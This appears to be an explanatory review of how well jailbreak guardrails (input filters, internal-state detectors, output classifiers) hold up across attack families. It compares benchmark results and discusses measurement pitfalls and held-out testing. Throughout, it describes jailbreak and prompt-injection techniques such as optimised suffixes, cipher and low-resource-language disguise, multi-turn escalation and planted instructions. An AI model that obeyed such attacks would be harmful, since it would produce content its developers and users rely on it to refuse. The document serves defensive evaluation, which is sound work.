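# Do jailbreak guardrails generalise across attack types, and do they work better in combination?

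## Guardrails, jailbreak families and how both are scored

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model produce output it would normally refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. Developers train models to refuse such requests. This training usually works when a request is plainly worded, but it is less reliable when an attacker hides the request in a story, puts it in code or spreads it over a conversation. Many developers therefore also use guardrails. A guardrail is a separate check on the model's input, internal activity or output, and it can stop the exchange.

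*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of the field, lists more than forty guardrails, most of them developed by separate research groups that each had their own favourite attacks to test against. Someone who has to protect a real system needs to know whether a guardrail that stops one kind of jailbreak also stops the others and, if none stops everything, whether several together will. The published answers are percentages, which are easy to misread.

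### The path of a request

When a user sends a harmful request as a jailbreak prompt to a fully protected chatbot, the text first reaches an input filter. A crude filter looks for keywords. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how improbable the text is and blocks anything above a threshold, which catches gibberish. Meta's Prompt Guard is a small classifier trained on attack prompts, and WildGuard is a full language model that judges whether a prompt is harmful. In one version of SelfDefend, a second model writes down what the user really wants before it judges the request.

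If the filter allows the prompt, it goes to the target model, which the guardrails are meant to protect. The target may refuse the prompt, in which case the attack fails without a guardrail's help. A detector can also monitor the target's internal states while it processes the prompt. GradSafe, for example, pairs the prompt with a compliant reply, calculates how the model's safety-critical parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely, and compares the result with the pattern that unsafe prompts produce. Such detectors need access to the model's weights, so a customer who can use a model only through a company's interface cannot add one.

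The last guardrail is an output classifier, such as Llama Guard or GuardReasoner, which checks the finished answer, usually together with the prompt. The answer is the most direct evidence of a jailbreak, because a successful jailbreak must produce harmful text. But an output classifier adds delay because it cannot start until the target has finished, whereas an input filter can save time by stopping the target before it writes anything. Wherever the block happens, the user gets a stock refusal instead of the answer. Several of these tools can filter inputs or classify outputs, and Wang and colleagues test WildGuard, Llama Guard and GuardReasoner in both roles.

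Some defences change the prompt instead of blocking it, and leave the rest to the target model. Self-reminder, for example, puts the user's text inside a fixed template that reminds the model to answer responsibly. "Defence" covers both these methods and the checks that allow or block, but "guardrail" properly covers only the checks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) separates the two in a six-stage scheme: safety training, input guards, input modification, intervention during inference, output refinement and output guards. A defence that only rewrites prompts gives no verdict, so its effect can be measured only in the final answer. It also affects the other defences it is combined with, because every later layer has to work with the rewritten prompt. SmoothLLM has features of both types. It makes several copies of the prompt with random changes to the characters, runs the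 target model on each, and takes a vote among the answers to decide whether the original was an attack.

### Five families of attack

Wang and colleagues group jailbreaks into five families, based partly on how the attacker produces the prompt and partly on its form. People share hand-written jailbreaks online, and these often give the model a character to play. The benchmark uses 1,000 of them from a collection called JailbreakHub. Optimised jailbreaks are produced by a search algorithm, which alters a string over hundreds of steps and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to comply. The best known, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), adds an unreadable suffix to the request, while AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm and produces readable text.

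In the model-generated family, a second language model writes the jailbreak prompts. With TAP (tree of attacks with pruning), it also revises its drafts based on the target's replies. Disguised jailbreaks hide the harmful aim, for instance by encoding the request in a cipher, splitting it into innocent-looking fragments, or translating it into a language such as Zulu or Bengali, for which developers have much less training data. Multi-turn jailbreaks spread the attack across a conversation in which no single message need look alarming. The benchmark includes two of these, ActorAttack, which is a fixed set of opening prompts, and X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan the conversation and adjust it as it goes.

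A guardrail's universality is the degree to which it works against all the jailbreak families. This depends on which list of families is used, and the lists differ. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test suite from an industry consortium, leaves out multi-turn attacks and divides single-turn attacks into eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. It also separates the attack from the hazard, the kind of harm requested. Any attack can be combined with any hazard, so a guardrail may do well across attacks but badly across hazards, or the reverse.

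### When an attack counts as a success

An attack has to get past both the guardrail and the target model. Write P for the prompt, R for the target's response and G for the harmful goal. The guardrail inspects some item X, which may be the prompt, an internal state or the response, and returns "allow" or "block". A judge then compares the response with the goal. Wang and colleagues define success as:

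guardrail(X) = allow **and** judge(R, G) = true

The judge is part of the experiment, not the protected system. In this benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4o scores each response from 1 to 5 for harm and detail, and only a 5 counts as a successful attack. An attack can therefore count as failed even when the target gave a partly harmful answer that scored a 4.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that meet the whole condition. The guardrail pass rate (PGR) is the share of attacks that the guardrail lets through, regardless of how the target responds. Lower values of both are better for the defender.

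A filter can let most attack prompts through even when few of the attacks succeed. Wang and colleagues placed a perplexity filter in front of Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, and set its threshold at the highest perplexity among the plain harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test set. Averaged over nine attacks, 95.8% of the prompts passed the filter, but the attack success rate (ASR) was only 23.9%. The ASR without the filter was 23.7%, so nearly all the protection came from Llama's own safety training, and the 23.9% can't be read as a score for the filter.

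The filter blocked 38% of the GCG prompts, which have gibberish suffixes, and none from the other eight attacks. The slight rise in average ASR with the filter is probably noise. It comes from TAP and X-Teaming, which write new prompts on every run, so the model was tested on different prompts with and without the filter.

With the filter in front of Vicuna-13B, a weaker open model from 2023, 89.3% of attacks passed the filter and 57.0% of all attacks succeeded. Nearly two thirds of the prompts that got through to Vicuna produced a fully harmful answer, compared with roughly a quarter of those that got through to Llama. The filter did help in one case, stopping 96% of the GCG prompts tailored to Vicuna and reducing that attack's ASR from 89% to 3%.

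PGR is a fair comparison only between guardrails at the same point in the pipeline, because Wang and colleagues count passes differently for input filters and output classifiers. For input filters, they count every malicious prompt that gets through, including those the target then refuses. For output classifiers, they count a pass only when the classifier misses harmful content in a response, so refused attacks don't count and PGR equals ASR. On Llama-3-8B, WildGuard has a PGR of 35.2% as an input filter and 15.8% as an output classifier, which makes it look more than twice as good in the second position. By ASR, it does slightly better as an input filter, at 14.3% against 15.8%.

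A guardrail that blocked everything would score zero on both measures but be useless. The third measure, the false positive rate (FPR), is the share of harmless requests that the guardrail blocks. It depends heavily on which harmless requests the tester picks. Wang and colleagues use 805 everyday instructions from AlpacaEval and 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, which are benign but designed to look toxic. The worst guardrail on AlpacaEval blocked 8.3% of requests, while the worst on OR-Bench, a version of SelfDefend, blocked 22.1%.

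### How many attempts the attacker gets

Language models answer with some randomness, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed on the next try. Suppose four harmful requests are each tried five times. One succeeds every time, two succeed once each, and one never succeeds. Seven of the twenty attempts worked, so the average attack success rate (ASR) is 35%. If a request counts as broken when any of its attempts succeeds, the ASR is 75%. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting a request only when every attempt succeeds, which gives 25%. The any-attempt rule is appropriate when an attacker needs only one good answer and can keep trying, while the every-attempt rule measures how reliable an attack is.

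If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which rises quickly with N. Luo and Han show this effect without any jailbreak. In control runs, they sent 100 plain harmful requests to several models, with separate runs of 5, 15, 36 and 80 attempts per request. The first column below gives the average success rate over the 80-attempt run, and the others give the share of requests that succeeded at least once.

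| Target model | Average per attempt | Any of 5 | Any of 15 | Any of 36 | Any of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 32.9% | 58% | 83% | 94% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.0% | 16% | 22% | 26% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 4.6% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.5% | 5% | 5% | 6% | 9% |

Vicuna's ASR can be 33% or 98% depending only on the counting rule. For the stronger models the curve flattens early, which means the chance of success varies widely between requests. The same variation appears with an actual jailbreak, which Luo and Han label Adaptive. It succeeded on 11.9% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4 and broke 44% of requests within 15 attempts. If every request had carried the same 11.9% chance on each attempt, 15 attempts would have broken about 85% of them. This variation in request difficulty could also lead two defences to miss the same input.

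Published comparisons have mixed the two ways of counting. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticises a well-known one in which an attack called Generation Exploitation scored 89% on a Llama 2 model and GCG scored 31%. Generation Exploitation had 392 sampled responses per request, from which a scoring model picked the most promising, while GCG had only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per try will succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. The same team then sampled 50 responses to each of 160 unaltered requests from another study, at a setting that makes the model's output highly random, and reached 83% on the smaller Llama 2 chat model. The best jailbreak in that study had scored 88%, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but a new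 attack clearly ought to beat simply repeating the request.

### What the judge gets wrong

Researchers disagree on what counts as a successful jailbreak. Maple and colleagues, who could not reproduce some published attack success rates (ASRs), found that success may mean that the model did not explicitly refuse, that it made a substantive attempt to answer, or that the answer fulfilled the harmful purpose. The choice can change the ASR substantially. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which the experimenters submitted unchanged requests several times. The ASR was 100% when a check looked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model graded the answers, and 42% when people read them informally.

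Even with an agreed definition, judges make mistakes, and the mistakes do not cancel out. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is then:

measured ASR = t × α + f × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems are equally unsafe, with α at 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but one system scores 46% and the other 60%. The difference comes entirely from the kind of error the judge makes. The first score corresponds to a judge that catches 76% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, and the second to one that catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. A judge's accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether it treats two systems alike, or two attacks, or the same model with and without a guardrail.

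Automated judges have large measured error rates. Against human labels, the panel that Maple and colleagues use passed 16.4% of violating responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as violating. Those rates cannot hold across their whole benchmark. By the formula, a judge that flagged 37.9% of safe responses everywhere could not produce an overall rate below 37.9%, but the panel's rate under attack was 18.65%. Most likely, the human-labelled sample contained more borderline answers than the full run, where plain refusals are easy to score. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise. Luo and Han tested four judge models on a sample that deliberately included doubtful cases, and accuracy ranged from 69% to 90%.

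Multi-turn attacks cause different problems for judges. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks, Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. A GPT judge did this far less often but agreed poorly with people on some target models. Llama Guard is also a common output classifier. If a test uses the same model, with the same settings, as both guardrail and judge, the judge will score every response that passes the guardrail as safe, and the measured ASR will be zero whatever the responses contain.

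## How guardrails score across attack families

### What "generalise" can mean

Researchers use "generalisation" to mean four different things. A guardrail that catches role-play jailbreaks may also catch requests written in cipher (transfer to another attack family) or new role-play prompts (transfer within a family). It may also keep working after a company replaces the target model behind its chatbot, or stop a different kind of threat. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others.

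Prompt injection is the usual example of a different threat. An attacker plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, and the model obeys them as if the user had written them. The planted text need not ask for anything harmful in itself, which is why *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) treats injection as a problem of "instruction-boundary confusion" and not just of harmful text. A guardrail trained to recognise requests for weapons may not flag a sentence telling an assistant to forward an email.

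A guardrail's universality is also distinct from the absence of universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is one method that works for many harmful requests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a test of commercial models, counts a jailbreak as universal if its attack success rate (ASR) is above 75% in at least one domain of misuse. Its testers found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but neither random search nor expert-guided search found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

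That is a good result for Claude and GPT, but it doesn't show that their safeguards are universal. An attacker without a universal jailbreak may still succeed often by using a different trick for each request. A guardrail could also block eight attacks completely and miss a ninth, which could then serve as a universal jailbreak.

### Thirteen configurations against nine attacks

Wang and colleagues tested nine tools in thirteen configurations. They ran Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner once on inputs and once on outputs. They ran SelfDefend in two versions, a direct one that looks for harmful passages in the prompt and one that first writes down what the user wants. The other tools were the perplexity filter, SmoothLLM, Prompt Guard, GradSafe and Gradient Cuff. Gradient Cuff estimates how sharply slight changes to a prompt alter the target model's tendency to refuse, and blocks the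 prompt if the effect is large.

Most of the nine attacks were introduced earlier with the five families. Of the rest, LLM-Fuzzer uses a language model to mutate human-written jailbreak templates, DrAttack splits a request into fragments, and MultiJail supplies harmful requests in Bengali. The table gives the guardrail pass rate (PGR), in per cent, for six configurations that judge the prompt rather than the finished answer, with Llama-3-8B as the target.

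| Attack and family | Prompts | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner | SelfDefend (intent) | Gradient Cuff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakHub (hand-written) | 1,000 | 0 | 56 | 3 | 1 | 29 | 6 |
| GCG (optimised) | 100 | 8 | 39 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 14 |
| AutoDAN (optimised) | 100 | 42 | 48 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 2 |
| TAP (model-generated) | 100 | 94 | 46 | 6 | 7 | 18 | 9 |
| LLM-Fuzzer (model-generated) | 100 | 0 | 68 | 0 | 2 | 13 | 48 |
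| DrAttack (disguised) | 100 | 94 | 84 | 50 | 36 | 13 | 13 |
| MultiJail, Bengali (disguised) | 315 | 100 | 95 | 80 | 35 | 58 | 15 |
| ActorAttack (multi-turn) | 600 | 99.5 | 97 | 76 | 74 | 77 | 65 |
| X-Teaming (multi-turn) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 97 | 71 |

Prompt Guard's average PGR over the nine attacks is 59.7%, but few of its individual results are close to that. It blocked every hand-written jailbreak but let through 94% of TAP's prompts and all of the Bengali ones, so testing it only on jailbreaks collected from the internet would miss these failures.

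WildGuard, a much larger model, passed at most 6% of the prompts from each of five quite different attacks, but it passed half of the DrAttack prompts, 80% of the Bengali prompts and 98% of the X-Teaming prompts. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, came closest to universality on single-turn attacks, where its worst PGR was 36%. Gradient Cuff did better than GuardReasoner on both disguised attacks but passed nearly half of the LLM-Fuzzer prompts, whereas Prompt Guard and WildGuard blocked every LLM-Fuzzer prompt.

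An attack's family only roughly predicts how well a guardrail will block it. TAP and LLM-Fuzzer both use a language model to write prompts, but Prompt Guard let through 94% of TAP's prompts and none of LLM-Fuzzer's. LLM-Fuzzer starts from human templates, so a classifier may treat its prompts much like hand-written jailbreaks. In the optimised family, GradSafe let through 4% of AutoDAN's prompts and 77% of GCG's. Testing one attack per family is therefore not enough to establish a guardrail's score for that family.

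No configuration defended well against X-Teaming. Without a guardrail, its ASR on Llama-3-8B was 91%, and eleven of the thirteen configurations left it above 90%. SmoothLLM lowered it to 85% and Gradient Cuff to 64%. The ASR was 95% or 96% with each of the three output classifiers, even though they can read the conversation as well as the answer, which should help against an attack spread over several turns.

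The averages depend heavily on X-Teaming, and GuardReasoner looks strong or mediocre depending on whether the test includes it. As an input filter, GuardReasoner had the lowest mean ASR of any configuration, at 13.5%, but X-Teaming accounts for about three quarters of that figure. Over the other eight attacks, GuardReasoner's mean ASR is 3.7%, compared with 15.2% for Llama with no guardrail.

It is harder to say whether X-Teaming succeeds because it takes several turns or because it adapts. ActorAttack partly separates the two, since its prompts are fixed. Between 65% and 99.5% of its prompts got past the six configurations in the table, though an innocent-looking opening message gives an input filter little to detect. Its ASR was 22.7% with no guardrail and 10.7% with the best one, GuardReasoner on outputs. Most guardrails changed the ASR only modestly, and SmoothLLM raised it well above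 the rate with no defence.

### Input filters and output classifiers miss different attacks

Attack success rate (ASR) is the only metric that allows a fair comparison between input filters and output classifiers. On Vicuna-13B, which is a more informative target than Llama because it refuses less, LLM-Fuzzer succeeded 1% of the time when WildGuard checked inputs and 41% when it checked outputs. With GuardReasoner, the rates were 4% and 48%. DrAttack succeeded more often when the guardrail checked inputs, with rates of 33% on inputs and 9% on outputs for WildGuard, and 15% and 4% for GuardReasoner.

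Even with the same underlying model, the attacks that a guardrail misses depend on whether it checks the prompt or the target's answer. DrAttack's fragments look harmless in the prompt, but the target's answer reassembles the harmful content, which an output classifier can then recognise. The LLM-Fuzzer result needs more caution because that attack made up to 200 queries and generated new prompts for each defence, so the two positions were not tested on the same inputs.

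### How firm the percentages are

Six of the nine attacks have only 100 prompts each, so a rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about ±10 percentage points. Sampling error could therefore explain the difference between Prompt Guard's 42% and Llama Guard's 48% on AutoDAN, but not the difference between 0% and 94%.

Noise can be much larger for attacks that write new prompts on every run. On Vicuna, TAP's ASR was 53% with no guardrail and 83% behind a perplexity filter that blocked none of its prompts. LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming also write new prompts each time, so moderate differences between guardrails on these three attacks deserve little weight.

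Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, reran much of the same suite on Llama-3-8B, so the two sets of results can be compared directly. They repeated each test with four random seeds. Most guardrails gave the same results each time, but Gradient Cuff's PGR on the Bengali prompts averaged 16.1%, with a standard deviation of 6.7 points. For Prompt Guard, the two teams reported identical results on five attacks.

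The original benchmark and the rerun disagree sharply on ActorAttack. Prompt Guard let through 99.5% of the attacks in the original and 0% in the rerun. Gradient Cuff's rate fell from 64.8% to 0.3%, while WildGuard's rate on inputs rose from 75.7% to 96.2%. Perhaps the two teams gave the guardrails different parts of the conversation or formatted it differently. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the ActorAttack figures for individual guardrails are the least reliable in the table.

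The rerun also shows how much the definition of PGR matters. On the hand-written jailbreaks, both teams measured an ASR of 6.1% with Llama Guard as an output classifier. The original benchmark also reports a PGR of 6.1%, because it counts only harmful answers that the classifier missed. Zhang and colleagues count every answer that the classifier allowed, including Llama's own refusals, so their PGR is 96.6%. A reader who compared the two PGRs without knowing that the definitions differed would think Llama Guard had stopped working.

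### Variation inside a family

Even hand-written jailbreaks differ greatly in how easy they are to detect, though benchmarks usually report a single number for all of them. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) gives separate results for individual hand-written jailbreaks on Guanaco-13B, an open model. It reports AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen jailbreak as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt, so random guessing would score 0.5.

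Perplexity had an AUC of 0.96 on a jailbreak that dictates how the answer must begin, but 0.01 on one that forbids the usual wording of a refusal. An AUC of 0.01 means that perplexity ranked nearly all of those jailbreaks as less suspicious than ordinary text. GradSafe scored 0.92 on AIM, a well-known role-play prompt, and 0.54 on another role-play prompt called Evil Confidant, so good detection of one jailbreak can fail to transfer even to a similar one in the same family.

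An experiment in *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much examples of one attack help against further prompts from the same attack. The guardrail consists of two language-model agents. The input agent compares each prompt with a store of known jailbreaks, and the output agent checks the target model's answers. When the output agent catches an attack that the input agent missed, the system adds the prompt to the store.

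Starting with an empty store, the input agent soon caught nearly all prompts from AIM, AutoDAN and two other attacks whose prompts vary little in meaning. It learned much less from examples of TAP and of PAIR, an older attack in which a language model also rewrites its prompt after each reply. On a mixed set of attacks, its detection rate rose from 3% to 80% after about 90 attack prompts. A defender can therefore quickly learn to detect some attacks after seeing the first examples, but a few examples of TAP are not enough to catch the next TAP prompt.

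### Changing the target model

An input filter reads only the prompt, so its verdict on a fixed prompt doesn't depend on the target model. WildGuard let through 79.7% of the Bengali prompts whether the target was Llama or Vicuna. The target does affect how often the prompts that get through succeed. With WildGuard in place, the Bengali prompts had an ASR of 4.4% on Llama and 18.7% on Vicuna.

Detectors that work from the target's internal states can fail outright on some target models. GradSafe's average PGR rose from 64.0% on Llama to 99.5% on Vicuna, so it blocked almost nothing on Vicuna. Gradient Cuff's rose from 26.9% to 57.2%, and it lost its partial success against X-Teaming, where the ASR rose from 64% to 93%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Vicuna's weaker safety training. Both methods detect a harmful request by looking for signs that the target would refuse it, and there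 are fewer of these signs in a model that seldom refuses.

In one exception to this pattern, Gradient Cuff blocked all 315 Bengali prompts when the target was Vicuna, compared with 85% when it was Llama. The benchmark contains no harmless Bengali requests, so it can't show whether the detector recognised the attacks or would block anything in Bengali.

### From jailbreaks to prompt injection

Wang and colleagues also ran their language-model guardrails on 203 prompt injections from a public dataset. These guardrails read instructions too, so an injection could take over the guardrail itself. In the test, they kept assessing the input for safety and did not start producing unrelated text. But they were poor at blocking the injections, and the team judges their ability to do so "modest at best". The test left out Prompt Guard, the one tool in the benchmark that Meta designed for injections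 as well as jailbreaks, because it covered only guardrails built on full language models.

In the rerun by Zhang and colleagues, Llama Guard passed every prompt in a different set of injections, while the direct version of SelfDefend passed 19.3%. The ASR with Llama Guard in place was still only 1.3%, so the target itself resisted nearly all of these attacks. Llama Guard may have missed the injections because Meta trained it to sort text into categories of harm, and an injection may not belong to any of them. A guardrail's jailbreak score doesn't show how well it protects against injections.

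### Two later benchmarks

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 test whether the uneven pattern holds elsewhere. The closer in design, *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026), introduces guardrails for systems that keep the user's prompt encrypted throughout, so the company running the model can't read it. These guardrails operate on the encrypted text and gave the same verdict as the ordinary versions in 99.7% of cases, so the results also apply to those versions.

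The test used 2,215 prompts from six of the nine attacks, again with Llama-3-8B as the target. It included Llama Guard 3, a later version of the Llama Guard in the first benchmark. The newer version improved on five of the six attacks:

| Attack | Original Llama Guard, PGR | Llama Guard 3, PGR |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakHub (hand-written) | 56% | 34% |
| GCG | 39% | 3% |
| AutoDAN | 48% | 21% |
| DrAttack | 84% | 39% |
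| MultiJail, Bengali | 95% | 37% |
| ActorAttack | 97% | 98.5% |

The columns come from separate studies, but the prompts appear to be much the same, because GradSafe's PGRs in the two studies agree to within a percentage point on every attack except ActorAttack. Retraining on better data seems to have helped with different kinds of single-turn attacks, including those in Bengali, but not at all with the multi-turn attack.

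The other guardrails in the test did worse. GradSafe let through 99.8% of ActorAttack prompts. JBShield, which compares the target model's internal state with stored patterns for harmful and jailbreak prompts, let through 99.2% of them and at least 46% of the prompts from every other attack. JBShield also did not change the ASR of any of the six attacks, so the prompts it blocked were ones that Llama would have refused anyway. Min and colleagues used only the model's final layer for JBShield, and the method might do better with a different choice of layer.

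The other study, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has the same lead author as the first benchmark. It tested guardrails on a simulated household robot that follows written instructions. GPT-4o planned the robot's actions, and five attacks disguised 300 dangerous instructions, such as ones that would start a fire. With no guardrail, the harm occurred in the simulator in 47.7% of cases.

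The table shows the bypass rate, which is the percentage of dangerous instructions for which the guardrail never intervened, for two classifiers and RoboSafe. The classifiers read either the instruction or the robot's finished plan, and RoboSafe checks each action just before the robot carries it out. All three use only text.

| Attack | Llama Guard 3 Vision, instruction | Llama Guard 3 Vision, plan | EMBGuard, instruction | EMBGuard, plan | RoboSafe |
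|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRobot: invented context | 38 | 44 | 29 | 36 | 6 |
| BadRobot: order to act despite refusing | 24 | 46 | 8 | 40 | 17 |
| BadRobot: harmless rewording | 67 | 48 | 35 | 43 | 6 |
| POEX: optimised suffix | 56 | 44 | 29 | 36 | 4 |
| RoboPAIR: model-generated | 15 | 41 | 65 | 35 | 4 |

When checking instructions, the two classifiers do better on different attacks. Llama Guard let through 15% of RoboPAIR's prompts, compared with 65% for EMBGuard, but EMBGuard did better on the other four attacks. The uneven performance seen in chatbot guardrails therefore also appears with different tools and attacks and a different kind of harm.

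When the same classifiers read the plan instead of the instruction, their bypass rates varied much less between attacks, spanning 8 points instead of 52 for Llama Guard and 9 instead of 57 for EMBGuard. A plausible reason is that the attacks disguise the instruction, while a plan for starting a fire looks much the same however the attacker asked for it. But the mean bypass rates rose, from 40% to 44% for Llama Guard and from 33% to 38% for EMBGuard. Llama Guard also blocked far more safe instructions when it read the plan, 21.7% compared with 2.7%.

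RoboSafe's low bypass rates across the table don't show that it can recognise attacks, because it also intercepted 91% of safe instructions. QGuard, which prompts a model with a series of yes-or-no safety questions, is an even clearer example from the chatbot tests. In the rerun by Zhang and colleagues, it blocked every prompt from all six attacks, but also nearly all the harmless requests.

### Newer guardrails

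SelfGrader, the guardrail Zhang and colleagues propose, has the most even results of any practical tool in their comparison. It asks a language model to grade a prompt's harmfulness from 0 to 100 and, separately, its harmlessness. It calculates each score from the probabilities the model assigns to all the possible grades, not just the grade it would write down, and then combines the two scores. On Llama-3-8B, it let through no prompts from AutoDAN, DrAttack or ActorAttack, 1.3% of the hand-written jailbreaks, 2% of the GCG prompts and 11.8% of the Bengali prompts. Its average false positive rate (FPR) was 1.9%.

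These results are much better than those of the 2025 guardrails, and the low FPR rules out indiscriminate blocking. But they come from one team's test of its own method, and the 0% for ActorAttack comes from the same rerun in which Prompt Guard and Gradient Cuff also unexpectedly stopped that attack. The method needs graded examples in its instructions; without them, its average PGR rose from 2.5% to 70.3%.

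GuardrailAgent's full version, with a well-filled store and summaries of published attack methods, also did well against all the attack types. It caught at least 98% of the prompts from fixed templates and simple encodings. TAP and PAIR were harder to detect, with rates between 70% and 91% depending on the target. Chang and colleagues chose weak older models as targets, including Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5, so that blocking attacks would depend mostly on the guardrail.

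The tools they used for comparison each caught far more of some attacks than others. Prompt Guard caught every AIM prompt but none of the requests encoded in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Llama Guard 4, which checked both prompts and answers, caught every Base64 request but only 49% of the AIM prompts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that another guard model's performance also depended on the attack. The ASR against it was 3% for a genetic search and 19% for an attack driven by a language model, even though the second attack had far fewer tries.

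A guardrail's score can also vary widely within one type of attack. Chang and colleagues and the first benchmark both tested the 86-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard. It let through 8% of the GCG prompts written for Llama-3-8B and 2% for Vicuna-13B, but 40% for Vicuna-7B and 82% for ChatGLM3, a Chinese open model. On AutoDAN the difference between the studies was reversed, with roughly 40% of prompts getting through in the first benchmark and none in the later study.

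GuardrailAgent's scores also leave it uncertain how well it would recognise new attacks. Its stores draw on public jailbreak collections and papers that describe attack methods, and the named attacks in the test have all been published. Its high detection rates therefore show that it recognises documented attacks, which is easier than recognising an attack that nobody has yet described.

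## Tests on attacks and datasets kept out of training

GuardrailAgent scored well on attacks already documented in its stores. To estimate how well a guardrail will perform on unfamiliar attacks, researchers run a held-out test, in which they keep some attacks or datasets out of its training and test it on those. Guardrails usually score lower on held-out tests than on ordinary ones, sometimes by a wide margin.

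### Why a random split flatters a guardrail

Developers often train a classifier on prompts pooled from many public datasets and set aside a random tenth or fifth of them for testing. But prompts from the same dataset tend to share wording and format, because the same people or program wrote them. Most test prompts therefore closely resemble training prompts, and a classifier can score well just by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

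This is easiest when a dataset is entirely harmful or entirely harmless. If the only emails in the pool come from an archive of ordinary office mail, a classifier can learn that emails are safe. Every email in a random test set from the same pool is also safe, so the test won't show that this rule misses every attack sent by email.

Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, measured the effect on a small scale. Akhi trained DeBERTa-v3, a language model often used for classifying text, on synthetic prompts built from templates. It scored 100% on a random tenth of the training pool, but 70.1% of those test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. Akhi then used a test set with new documents, new attack wordings and three types of attack that were missing from training: encoded instructions, instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages.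 Accuracy fell to 75.5%, compared with the 66.0% that calling every prompt an attack would have scored.

The classifier caught every injection of the types it had trained on, despite the new wording. It also caught 88% of the split instructions, but only 18% of the encoded ones. Adding 24 examples of these two types to the training data raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test that mixed the remaining examples with harmless prompts.

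The training data for this repair contained no harmless encoded prompts, and the classifier apparently learned to treat the encoding itself as the attack. When Akhi tested it on harmless prompts in new encodings, it wrongly flagged 91% of them, up from 8% before the repair.

IBM researchers had presented a larger held-out test in 2024, described in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025). They trained four simple classifiers on 18 datasets and tested them on unused prompts from those datasets and on nine other datasets. A random forest based only on which words a prompt contained caught 62% of attacks from the familiar datasets and 40% from the new ones. BERT, an older relative of DeBERTa, fell from 92% to 75%. DeBERTa fell least, from 96% to 91%, but its precision and recall imply that its false positive rate (FPR) rose from 0.4% to 2.9%.

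In this test, DeBERTa was competitive with much larger guardrails. Zizzo and colleagues suggested that public datasets might cover the range of jailbreaks well enough for a small classifier to suffice, or might be too narrow to reveal any advantage of the larger guardrails. The held-out data included only 376 malicious prompts, many of them hand-written jailbreaks or plain harmful requests, so the test could not show which explanation was right.

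### Leaving out one dataset at a time

The result of a single held-out test depends on which datasets the researchers happen to keep out. Leave-one-dataset-out testing reduces this problem by keeping out each dataset in turn. Suppose a pool contains two harmless datasets, office emails and trivia questions, and two malicious ones, role-play jailbreaks and emails with hidden instructions. The researchers train four classifiers, each on three of the datasets, and test each on the fourth. The scores here are invented:

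| Round | Training data | Test data | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trivia, role-play, malicious emails | Office emails | 60% |
| 2 | Office emails, role-play, malicious emails | Trivia | 98% |
| 3 | Office emails, trivia, malicious emails | Role-play | 82% |
| 4 | Office emails, trivia, role-play | Malicious emails | 20% |

In round 4, the classifier is trained only on harmless emails, so it lets most of the malicious ones through. In round 1, it is trained only on malicious emails and blocks many ordinary ones. The average score is 65%, although a classifier trained on a random part of all four datasets might score 99%.

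Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this method to 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. The datasets covered plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract secrets, and harmless text. Fomin merged two similar datasets, so the test had 17 rounds.

The classifiers were linear probes. A probe takes the numbers inside a language model after it has read a prompt, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means the prompt is probably an attack. Probes need little extra computation because the model already calculates these numbers.

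Fomin compared leave-one-dataset-out testing with ordinary cross-validation, which splits the pooled prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part in turn. Fomin measured performance by AUC, which is 1 when every attack ranks as more suspicious than every harmless prompt.

| Model whose internals the probe reads | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
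| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

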